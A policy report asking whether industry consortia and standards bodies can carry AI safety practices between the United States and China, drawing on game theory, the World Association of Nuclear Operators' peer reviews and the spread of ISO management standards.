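# Can industry consortia and standards bodies carry AI safety norms across rival states?

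## How private bodies set standards, and what it takes for a norm to cross between rivals

Industry consortia and standards bodies are private organisations that write common rules for products, industrial processes and the way firms manage themselves. Firms from states hostile to each other often belong to the same organisations. Some of these organisations have spread a practice between rival states, while others have split along political lines. Whether they can spread safety practices between rivals is again an important question because two rival states, the United States and China, account for most of the world's progress in artificial intelligence. If only one side's companies follow a safety practice, the other side's systems remain as risky as before, and the careful companies may lose their lead.

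An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how developers test, secure and release powerful models. The United States and China already have some common ground. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) coded 44 government and company documents from both countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. Even where the overlap has lasted, two companies can worry about the same danger and still each prefer that the other take on the burden of preventing it.

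### Types of private body

A standard prescribes the behaviour or characteristics of people or things, often in technical terms. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes standards as more explicit than most social norms and, unlike government regulations, voluntary until a law adopts them as a technical basis. It identifies four ways product standards arise. A public agency with sole authority may write one. Several agencies may compete, and the one that controls the most desirable market tends to win. Private firms may develop rival specifications and let the market choose, as happened with the Blu-ray disc. Or a wide range of interested parties may cooperate inside one private organisation that everyone recognises as the proper forum.

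Standards bodies take that last route, writing technical or management standards through an open procedure. The largest are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both with secretariats in Geneva, which together produced 80 to 85 percent of international product standards around 2010. Each country sends one national body and has one vote in the final stages. Engineers and other specialists draft the standards in committees, and most of them come from firms that pay their costs. Under ISO rules, a draft passes when two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so no single country has a formal veto. The members also aim at consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition. An objection counts only if a national body gives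 a technical reason for it, and committees have overruled objections that lacked one, so a government has little ability to block a text for purely political reasons.

Countries with equal votes in a standards body do not have equal influence. Büthe and Mattli asked standards managers in American and European firms whether standards should be developed primarily at the international level, and 93 percent of the Europeans agreed, compared with 52 percent of the Americans. They attribute the gap to domestic organisation. A European country usually has a single national body, structured much like ISO, which learns of new projects early and arrives with one position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations that treat such information as a commercial asset. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), a summary of their book *New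 Global Rulers*, they add that American interests tend to prevail in financial rule-making, where American institutions do present a single position. On this account, domestic organisation explains more of a country's influence than economic weight does. However, the evidence covers firms from allied countries, so it does not show how well the pattern holds between adversaries.

An industry consortium is a group of firms that writes specifications or practices for its members. It sets its own entry rules, so it can move faster than ISO and also keep a rival state's firms out. A self-regulatory body can also examine or punish its members. The table gives the usual arrangement for each type, but real organisations mix them.

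| Type of body | Who may join | How it decides | What follows if a member breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | National bodies, or any interested expert or firm | Committee drafts, consensus, then a formal vote | Usually nothing from the body itself; buyers, certifiers or the law may react |
| Industry consortium | Firms that meet its entry rules and pay its fees | A board or the members, often with more weight for founders | Loss of membership or of the right to use its mark |
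| Self-regulatory body | Firms in one industry, sometimes as a condition of doing business | A board drawn largely from the industry | Inspection, reprimand, fine or expulsion |

### Coordination problems

Some rules hold without punishment. Suppose two sides must choose between standard A and standard B, and their products work together only if they choose the same one. Side 1 prefers A and side 2 prefers B. In each cell below, the first number is side 1's payoff and the second is side 2's.

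| | Side 2 chooses A | Side 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Side 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have settled on A, side 2 would still prefer that both used B. But if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0, so it stays. This is a coordination problem: each side gains by matching the other, and an agreed standard enforces itself. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein calls an arrangement self-enforcing only if leaving it brings an immediate loss that comes from the act of leaving, without anyone having to retaliate. Büthe and Mattli describe a case of mismatched standards from the early twentieth century, when a fire destroyed much of Baltimore. Fire companies arrived from Washington, Philadelphia and New York but largely stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

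In a coordination problem, the parties disagree over which standard to choose. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this pattern in broadcasting, telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies. States disagreed over points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which one party can gain only at another's expense, and their relative power largely explained who won. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled how long such disputes last when two states hold out for different versions of a deal, each hoping that the other will concede. The expected delay grows with the gap between the two versions and with how much the states care about the future. Halving the rate at which they discount later payoffs doubles the expected delay. States therefore have reason to hold out for a long time over a standard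 that will shape a market for decades.

The zeros in the table depend on a side getting nothing from its standard unless the other side shares it, which may not hold between large blocs. If the home market alone is worth 2.5 points to a side that keeps its preferred standard, side 2 earns 2.5 by using B by itself and only 2 by joining side 1 on A. Side 2 therefore leaves, and the two standards persist side by side even though neither side has cheated.

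### Collaboration problems and slow detection

A safety rule often has a different structure. Let each side choose whether to comply with a costly precaution.

| | Side 2 complies | Side 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Side 1 cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If side 2 complies, side 1 gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If side 2 cheats, side 1 gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. Side 1 does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for side 2, so both cheat and get 1, when both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a collaboration problem in which each side gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it. Stein concluded that agreements of this kind need ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance.

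The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal apply the same division to private rules. Their *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000) separates standards that address a prisoner's dilemma from those that address a coordination problem. Their later article, *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance* (2009), reserves the term "regulatory standard-setting" for voluntary standards of business conduct that address a prisoner's dilemma, such as those on labour rights and the environment. Such a scheme may need to do everything a domestic regulator does: make rules, promote them, monitor compliance, judge disputes and impose sanctions. A technical committee mainly does the first of these.

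Repetition can restore compliance if cheating is discovered soon enough. Suppose the two sides play the second table round after round. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next round compared with the present one. A low d may reflect impatience, or doubt that there will be a next round. Suppose also that if one side cheats, the other discovers it after k rounds and then stops cooperating for good.

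A side that always complies earns 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

A side that cheats earns 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

4(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k / (1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^k, that is, when d^k ≥ 1/3.

If cheating is discovered after one round, d must be at least 0.33, so even a rather short-sighted firm will comply. The minimum rises to 0.76 for discovery after four rounds and 0.91 after twelve. In each case, payoffs at the moment of discovery must count for at least a third as much as payoffs today. A company that expects next year's model to decide who leads the industry may not give them that much weight. A larger prize for cheating also raises the required d. If the 4 in the table becomes a 5, d must be at least 0.50 for discovery after one round and 0.84 after four.

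Fearon derived the same relation in continuous time. In his model, an agreement is easier to enforce when the parties care more about the future, when cheating is detected sooner, when cheating gains them less, and when a breakdown would do them more harm. If they could detect and respond to a breach immediately, there would be no enforcement problem. Compatibility standards come close to this, because a plug that does not fit the socket is noticed and rejected at once. But if an AI developer skips a safety test or runs it carelessly, outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong.

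The calculation makes cooperation look easier than it is in some respects. It assumes that defection is always discovered and that nobody raises a false alarm. It also uses the harshest available penalty, a permanent end to cooperation, and a milder one would require a still higher d. Stein doubted that repetition alone could sustain cooperation between states, since states can disappear and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation drives them to defect unless they have an agreement with monitoring. Companies in a fast-moving market have about as much reason to fear exploitation.

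Fearon also objects to sorting problems into one type or the other, as Stein did and as Snidal did in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation starts with bargaining over terms and then moves to enforcement. The objection is sound, so a single AI standard may contain parts with the structure of each table. Fearon adds that when the parties expect no version of a deal to be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and one of them may concede the terms with no intention of observing them. Quick agreement between rivals on a text, including a company pledge, may therefore be weak evidence that either will change its conduct.

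### How private standards spread, and how states stop them

Private standards spread through several channels, most of which change the payoffs in the tables. The simplest is the need to interoperate, which produces the zero payoffs when firms choose different standards. Buyers' demands can also change the payoffs in a collaboration problem, because large purchasers, including government agencies, often make compliance with a standard a condition of placing an order. If a firm that doesn't comply loses more than 1 point in sales, whatever its rival does, then the 4 for cheating drops below 3 and the 1 for mutual cheating drops below 0, so compliance is the better choice in every case. But the buyer has to know who complies. This requires conformity assessment, meaning the testing, audit or certification that shows whether a product or firm meets a standard, and buyers' demands are only as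 effective as that assessment is reliable.

Governments also give private standards force through rules on market access. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base laws that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. Büthe and Mattli argue that American manufacturers that ignore international standards give up fast-growing markets, because large developing countries such as India and Brazil write those standards into their regulations. A 1998 estimate put American sales lost to divergent national standards at $20 billion to $40 billion.

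Insurers can charge more to a firm that lacks a recognised safeguard, or refuse to cover it. Peer pressure depends on closer contact. Managers who meet regularly and see one another's results may not want theirs to be the worst. They also have a reason to care about their rivals' safety if the public and regulators judge the industry as a whole, because a disaster at the least careful firm can then shut down the most careful, even in another country. This reduces what each firm gains from letting its rivals fall behind on safety. The strength of this motive depends on whether managers believe the blame would spread, and a firm that expects to profit from a competitor's disaster doesn't have it.

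States can block each of these channels. The crudest way is to replace the common standard with a national one. In 1986, at the request of Japan's young ski industry, a Japanese safety association adopted design requirements that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. A government can also buy only from domestic suppliers, or recognise only certificates from domestic laboratories.

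States can also exert influence more subtly, through the private networks themselves. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join whichever node already has the most connections. Over time, these hubs become very hard to bypass. Firms build them for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can read the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few can watch everyone else. The state can also shut an adversary out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general condition as one in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

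A state can use this power only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies together had both in international bank messaging, and could watch the network as well as exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could watch but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. Markets with many suppliers and no central infrastructure are unlikely to give any state this power.

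A consortium that runs the only recognised test programme for a product is a hub in this sense, and so is a safety body that collects confidential reports from its members. The host country's government may order it to drop a foreign member, or may restrict what domestic members can share with that firm, as the United States does through its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The panopticon effect creates a separate difficulty for safety norms, because verification requires a firm to open its records to an outsider. If a rival government could compel the outsider to hand those records over, the firm has good reason to refuse inspection, even when it complies with every rule. Closer checking therefore puts a firm's secrets at greater risk. A coordination standard mostly avoids this conflict because nobody needs to inspect the firm.

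### The four steps, and where AI safety fits

Four steps lie between a published text and a safer industry: participation, in which a firm joins the body or the agreement; adoption, in which it accepts the text; implementation, in which it changes its conduct; and verification, in which others can check that it did. Completing one step doesn't guarantee the next, so a body with members from every major country may have no means of learning what any of them does. Implementation and verification are usually the hardest steps for a safety rule. They take little extra effort for a coordination standard, because a device that connects to the network has shown that its maker followed the specification. This report judges every case below, from reactor operators to AI developers, by these four steps.

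The AI norms at issue centre on two practices, frontier safety frameworks and evaluations. A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for its most capable models. It states which severe risks the developer tests for, the thresholds at which it regards a risk as serious, and what it does when a model crosses one, such as adding safeguards, tightening security or holding back a release. An evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or its safeguards. Testers may check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network, or whether users can get around its refusals. Frameworks depend on evaluations because developers need them to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

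Parts of this work resemble the first payoff table. Developers on both sides gain from common terms, a shared format for reporting incidents, and test methods that yield comparable scores, though they may disagree over whose version to use. A promise to act on a bad test result resembles the second table, because a developer that delays a model or spends heavily on safeguards bears the cost itself while a competitor that does neither moves ahead. Some measures, such as protecting a valuable model from theft or making a product reliable enough to sell, fit neither table because a firm would take them whatever its rivals did.

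A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), draws a similar division by considering which standards suit which group of countries. It assigns safety thresholds to like-minded states because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk. For a track that includes both the United States and China, it recommends process and management standards that could build trust, such as plans for responding to an incident. The payoff tables suggest caution even there. Agreeing on the format of an incident plan is a coordination problem, but a company that promptly reports its own incident may give an advantage to a rival that keeps quiet. Similarly, two laboratories can both gain from a common way to score an evaluation, but neither gains by publishing a score that delays its own model if the other's results stay private.

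## Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

The organisations that run nuclear power plants created a common safety body while the Cold War still divided them. In May 1989, three years after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, they met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Organisers said that nearly all of the 150 authorities then operating nuclear plants, in 31 countries, attended (*Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, Los Angeles Times). Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator and WANO's first chairman, told the meeting that it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". WANO has no direct link to any government, although the Soviet operators were arms of the state.

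Nuclear operators had reason to cooperate on safety whether or not their governments were on good terms. According to WANO's own history, they learned from Chernobyl that an event at one plant affected every plant. A Western utility with a clean record could face public hostility and new regulation because of a Soviet reactor. The American industry had been through the same experience in 1979, when a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body that inspects their plants. Rees, whose title *Hostages of Each Other* describes the utilities' position, credits self-regulation with a surprising improvement in American nuclear safety after the accident. WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

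### How a peer review works

WANO's main instrument is the peer review, in which experienced staff from other operators examine a plant. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant who had served on a review team, described the procedure in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. Each team has a leader and up to 25 reviewers. The leader must have ten years in the industry and have reached the level of plant manager. The reviewers need five years and a post such as shift supervisor or department head. Some come from abroad, and whenever possible each of WANO's regional centres supplies at least one. About six months before the visit, the plant sends the team its procedures, testing schedules, self-assessments and analyses of past events.

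The team then spends at least ten long working days on site. It assesses the plant against a document called *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which Kovynev likens to a description of an ideal nuclear station. Reviewers cover operations, maintenance, chemistry, engineering, radiological protection and training, as well as matters that cut across departments, such as fire protection and emergency preparedness. They watch crews at work and in the control-room simulator, interview staff, read records and pool their findings every day. They also check whether the plant has acted on WANO's earlier warnings about serious events elsewhere. Where the plant falls short, they write up an "area for improvement", with the facts they observed, the possible consequences and the likely causes.

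Before leaving, the team goes through the facts with the plant's managers to make sure they agree on them. It then presents the main problems to the company's chief executive in person. The written report goes only to the host company and WANO's regional centres. Reviewers do not talk to the press, and WANO gives third parties no information about a review.

After a bad report, the plant draws up corrective actions and the regional centre offers help with the difficult ones. A smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, usually returns after two years to see what has changed. A bad report does not lead to a fine or an order to shut down. Kovynev writes that reviewers are supposed to act as partners, not inspectors.

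### The regional centres and confidentiality

WANO divides its work among centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with an office in London. Each centre has its own board and supplies three members of the global board, so Moscow has as many regional seats as Atlanta. A Soviet plant could therefore deal mainly with the Moscow centre and did not have to answer to an American one.

WANO's stated reason for the secrecy, as Kovynev explains it, is that plant workers speak more freely when their words will not become public. Confidentiality probably also made membership easier for operators in the Soviet bloc to accept. A Soviet manager who admitted foreign experts had to consider what would happen if their criticisms reached Western newspapers or governments, and WANO's rule was designed to prevent that. This political benefit is an inference from how the rule works.

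Confidentiality can explain only so much, because WANO's first peer review came after the Soviet bloc and the Soviet Union itself had broken up. WANO started peer reviews as a voluntary pilot programme in 1991 and conducted the first in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. Operators who joined in 1989 agreed to exchange information, but they didn't have to admit foreign reviewers until hosting a review later became an obligation of membership. WANO's founding is therefore good evidence that private bodies can recruit members across hostile blocs, but much weaker evidence that they can verify what those members do.

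### What INPO had and WANO lacked

INPO could rely on pressure that WANO could not reproduce abroad, some of it from chief executives. INPO requires them to attend a meeting to discuss its evaluations of their plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success. Morris, whose company ran dozens of power plants, admitted knowing more about its two reactors in Michigan than about a pair of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

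Insurance also gave operators a financial reason to cooperate. The nuclear blogger Devanney points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents, in effect makes plant owners one another's insurers. Each therefore has money at stake in the others' conduct. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is close to compulsory, though nominally voluntary.

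The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors and can order them to close, stood behind both. How much its presence mattered is open to dispute. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the official was right, INPO's influence came more from the utilities' pressure on one another than from fear of the NRC. But the agency kept its legal powers even when it was reluctant to use them, and a utility that ignored INPO could not be sure that the reluctance would last. The NRC and INPO still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's submission under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

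The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted the inspection method of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but without most of the pressure that made American utilities act on the results. WANO's members answer to dozens of national regulators of uneven strength, and no common liability scheme binds a Russian operator to an American one. WANO's reviewers spoke directly to chief executives, but it gave plants no overall grade until after 2011, so executives had no scores by which to judge one another.

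### Evidence of effect

Nuclear Engineering International reported that WANO had carried out 500 peer reviews by 2013, 81 of them since 2011. George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, gave a frank account of its record in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2011), a lecture delivered five months after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Every commercial operator in the world was a member, and WANO had reviewed every station at least once, but its other results were less impressive.

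| What WANO expected of members | Position in August 2011, according to Felgate |
|---|---|
| A peer review every six years | 21 stations behind, some with gaps of 10 to 13 years |
| At least one event report per reactor per year | About 30 reactors sent none |
| Use of lessons from earlier events | 62 percent of the most important events in 2010 related directly to lessons already available |

The 30 non-reporting reactors made up about 7 percent of the world's total. The last row, on implementation, is more worrying because similar events still occurred after operators had received the relevant warnings.

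WANO also collects performance indicators, including how often reactors shut down automatically without warning and how much of their potential output they can deliver. Felgate reported that performance had improved over 20 years but had levelled off in the last five, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed. If reviews had mainly helped the weakest plants catch up, that gap should have narrowed.

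Nobody can say how much of the improvement WANO caused, because every operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. National regulators also tightened their rules over the same period, and owners had their own reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. The indicators also measure reliability better than the risk of a rare disaster, as a plant whose sea wall is too low can still run for years without interruption.

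The response to Fukushima is better evidence, because both WANO's requests and the operators' actions can be traced. On 17 March 2011, six days after the tsunami, WANO told its members to check whether they could cope with floods, earthquakes and a complete loss of power, and to reply by 13 May. It received replies for every commercial reactor in the world outside the two Fukushima stations. Operators reported 218 cases of emergency equipment that was not rated to withstand an earthquake and 203 cases of procedures that needed writing or revision. They admitted these weaknesses to a body that included their countries' rivals, which they might not have done if WANO published such replies. The replies didn't prove that anyone had fixed the problems, so WANO told its review teams to inspect the results on later visits.

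A weakness of self-reporting is that operators can hide events. Felgate (2012) gave an example in a second *Post-Fukushima WANO* lecture. In February 2012 the South Korean reactor Kori 1 lost all alternating-current power for 12 minutes and cooling for 19 minutes. The station manager hid the event from the regulator and from the company's own headquarters. An executive of the company had sat on the commission that redesigned WANO after Fukushima.

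### Fukushima and the reforms

Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman, said within weeks of the Fukushima accident that the industry had been overconfident. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), he acknowledged that WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to how reactors are operated but not to how they are designed. WANO later insisted that Fukushima "was not a failure of WANO", while conceding gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accident management, used fuel storage and, to some extent, design. This distinction is too generous, because WANO exists to prevent another Chernobyl and had paid little attention to what operators should do once an accident was under way.

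The reform commission consisted of 14 senior executives, including Americans, Chinese, Russians and Ukrainians. In October 2011, some 600 participants at a general meeting in Shenzhen, China, unanimously backed its proposals, according to *Moves to strengthen WANO* (World Nuclear News). The same meeting elected an executive of Rosenergoatom, the Russian state operator, as WANO's president. Members also agreed to sanctions for non-compliance, according to *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011). Because WANO keeps its dealings with members private, outsiders have little way of knowing whether it has ever imposed sanctions.

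By 2018 several of the changes were in place (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). WANO reviewed each plant every four years instead of six, with a follow-up halfway between reviews. It had also reviewed every member's head office at least once, reasoning that safety also depends on the people who control budgets and appointments. After each plant review, it now gave the plant a numerical safety rating relative to the rest of the world, which gave chief executives something closer to the scores that INPO used in the United States. These ratings are also confidential. WANO checks whether operators properly look after their plants' safety features, but it does not evaluate plant design or recommend changes to it.

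More frequent reviews also required more staff. The Paris Centre grew from 40 employees in 2010 to 157 in December 2025, according to WANO's *Paris Centre*.

### After February 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, nuclear operators from both countries belonged to WANO and to the same regional centre, in Moscow. Ukraine's nuclear power plants had been in the Moscow Centre since WANO's foundation. Their operator, Energoatom, had already agreed with the Moscow and Paris centres in October 2019 that Paris would conduct its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion began, WANO's global board approved Energoatom's request to transfer the company and all its plants to Paris, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian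 NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chornobyl plant, a separate member, followed in July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

The Czech, Hungarian and Slovak operators, which run Soviet-designed reactors, are also on the Paris Centre's membership list as of 2026. The list doesn't give joining dates, so it isn't evidence that they joined because of the war.

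WANO did not expel its Russian members, and the Moscow Centre remains one of its regional centres. The heads of Rosenergoatom and INPO both sit on WANO's global board in 2026. One Chinese company supplies a governor for the Moscow Centre, another supplies one for the Tokyo Centre, and a third belongs to the Paris Centre. WANO is also setting up a fifth regional centre in Shanghai. Tom Mitchell, who stepped down as chairman after six years, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that the industry had "remained united" through the war. The record on participation supports his claim. Other international bodies treated their Russian members quite differently.

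During the war, WANO has been introducing a new practice in both Russia and Ukraine called enhanced performance monitoring, in which specialists follow a plant's results between peer reviews. The Moscow Centre visited Russia's Novovoronezh plant in August 2024 to begin the monitoring (Atom Media, 2024), and Energoatom planned to start it at three Ukrainian plants in 2026.

Inspection has suffered more. Foreign experts could not visit Ukrainian plants after the pandemic and the invasion, so the South Ukraine plant assessed itself by WANO's method in 2025. Its team came from other Ukrainian plants and included secondees from the Paris Centre, according to Energoatom's *The SUNPP completes self-assessment using WANO methodology* (2025). Two more plants did the same by the end of the year. These self-assessments continue the practice, but without the outside judgement that gives a peer review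 much of its value. Russian forces also occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022, a danger that peer review cannot address.

Reviews of Russian plants have continued, though perhaps with a narrower range of reviewers. In July 2026, a 13-person team from the Moscow Centre finished a two-week review of the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant in the Russian Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* cites the plant's owner, Rosatom, as saying that the team found fewer areas for improvement than a 2022 review had. Rosatom called the reviewers international, but it named only one foreign country, China, in Atom Media's *The World's Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant Completes Scheduled WANO Moscow Center* release. Atom Media's *WANO peer review mission to the world's only floating nuclear power plant* notes that Chinese and Russian experts also carried out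 the previous follow-up visit. If this is typical, Russia's operators still receive peer reviews, but mostly from colleagues in countries on good terms with Moscow. Confidentiality helps hold WANO together, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how strict those reviews are.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Three conditions made WANO possible, and AI developers in the United States and China plainly lack two of them. One of the missing two is that nuclear operators don't compete directly. Electricity customers buy from plants on their own grid, so a Russian operator that skips maintenance takes no business from an American one. In the prisoner's dilemma between two firms, much of the reward for cheating comes from overtaking a careful rival. Nuclear operators would get almost none of that reward, and a disaster at the careless operator's plant would hurt both. AI developers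 sell similar products to many of the same customers, and a few months' lead can be very valuable.

Another condition is that running a power plant involves few military secrets. A visiting reviewer learns how the plant schedules repairs and trains its crews, which is of little use to a foreign army. But the results of an AI evaluation that covers hacking or weapons could interest a rival's armed forces as much as its safety researchers. Proposals for the United States and China to verify each other's AI systems face the same obstacle.

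The remaining condition is a visible accident that everyone in the industry regards as their own problem. AI has had no Chernobyl to bring its developers together, but incidents involving AI systems in 2026 may be starting to do so. Three Mile Island frightened American utilities into creating INPO, a national body. The international body, WANO, was created only after the consequences of Chernobyl crossed borders, and even then its founders needed three years. An incident at an American AI company could similarly lead to an American safety body while Chinese developers treat the incident as a foreign failure. Developers in both countries would have to believe that the public and regulators would blame them for each other's mistakes before they created a shared body.

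Even a sufficiently alarming incident would not make WANO's form of verification adequate for AI. A nuclear operator gains from fixing its own plant whether or not foreign operators fix theirs, so it doesn't need proof of what they have done. An AI company that delays a profitable model needs to know whether its rival has done the same, and it could not learn this from a confidential report to the rival's chief executive. WANO's four-year review cycle is also better suited to reactors that run for decades than to AI developers, which may release several generations of models between visits.

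The nuclear example applies best to the parts of an AI company's work that resemble running a plant, such as training staff, responding to emergencies and learning from other companies' accidents. WANO's members have shared that kind of knowledge through a war. They have mostly avoided reactor design, where companies such as Rosatom compete for exports. AI developers could likewise share operating knowledge without revealing how they build their models. But many of the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks address come from a model's capabilities, and advice on running a company well does little to reduce them.

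## Environmental and quality management standards in world trade

Manufacturers in most countries, including the United States and China, have adopted common management standards because their customers asked for them, whereas nuclear operators accepted foreign reviewers after an accident frightened them all. These standards describe how a firm should organise part of its work. ISO 9001 covers the quality of what a firm supplies, ISO 14001 covers its environmental effects, and the newer ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI.

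### What a certificate covers

ISO 9001 belongs to the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, which grew out of a British standard. The first firms received certificates in 1987. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) describes the certification process. The firm writes a quality manual that states its policy and sets out a procedure for each activity, from reviewing contracts to purchasing, production and inspection. It must also audit itself. An outside auditor, called a registrar, then reads the documents and checks that the firm follows them. Registrars include private testing companies, accounting firms and government laboratories. The process takes from nine months to more than two years, and in 1996 it cost an average of $187,000. A certificate typically lasts three years, with regular audits in between.

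ISO 14001 followed in 1996 and has much the same structure. A firm works out how its operations affect the environment, sets objectives, assigns people to meet them, audits the results and corrects what went wrong. An outside auditor checks that this cycle is in place.

Neither standard sets a required level of performance. An ISO 9001 certificate applies to a firm's processes, so a maker of mediocre shoes can hold one if it makes them the way its manual describes. Under ISO 14001, a plant that aims to cut its emissions by 2 percent and another that aims for 40 percent can both qualify. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, contrast standards of this kind with performance standards, which set the level of protection.

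These standards are probably easier for rival countries to accept because they don't set pollution limits. A committee can agree on how a firm should audit itself without agreeing on how much pollution to allow, although the amount of pollution is what matters to people living near the firm's plants.

### How trade spread the certificates

The number of ISO 9000 certificates worldwide grew almost sixfold between 1993 and 1998. The counts below come from an annual survey that the oil company Mobil started and ISO later took over.

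| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| Japan | 434 | 8,613 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

British firms' share of all certificates fell from 60 percent to 22 percent over this period. China went from almost no certificates to nearly as many as Japan. It has since overtaken every other country in ISO's surveys and now has far more certificates than the United States.

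Guler and colleagues used these counts to work out why the standard spread faster in some countries than in others. They followed 85 countries from 1993 to 1998 and looked at changes within each one, so that fixed national differences could not drive the result. For each country, they calculated its exposure to certification through trade:

exposure = the sum, over all trading partners, of (the partner's certificates in the previous year) × (the partner's share of the country's trade)²

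Suppose half of a country's trade is with a partner whose firms hold 10,000 certificates. That partner adds 0.5² × 10,000 = 2,500 to the country's exposure. A partner with the same number of certificates but a tenth of the country's trade adds 0.1² × 10,000 = 100.

The coefficient on this measure was 0.722. The model uses the logarithm of exposure, so a country whose exposure doubled would have about 65 percent more certificates, other things being equal. Competition had a smaller effect. A country would have about 11 percent more certificates if the number doubled among countries that traded in the same kinds of goods. Certificates also increased with government spending and foreign investment, which the researchers interpreted as signs of pressure from large customers, namely states and multinational companies. When they repeated the analysis with a simpler statistical method, only trade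 ties and foreign investment still had significant effects, so those two results are the most reliable.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, found a similar pattern for ISO 14001 in 108 countries over seven years. Trade encouraged firms to adopt the standard, but only if their country's main export markets had adopted it too. Critics of globalisation had argued that trade would instead drive environmental standards down as countries competed on cost.

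National totals cannot show whether buyers passed the standard to their suppliers. Corbett looked for evidence of this in a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries (*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, 2006). The common belief was that European firms sought certificates first and then required them of their suppliers, including those abroad, and that other firms in the suppliers' countries then followed, even if they sold nothing to Europe. Corbett identified four conditions that had to hold for this explanation to be true, and found the data consistent with it for at least part of the standard's spread.

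Exporters in poorer countries seem to have gained the most from ISO 9000 certification, perhaps because distant buyers knew little else about them. In *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, Clougherty and Grajek found that certification increased exports and inward investment in developing countries but had no effect in developed ones. Conditions at home also mattered. In *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied ISO 14001 in 139 countries and argue that firms receive mixed signals about a new standard while their country's institutions still disagree about its value.

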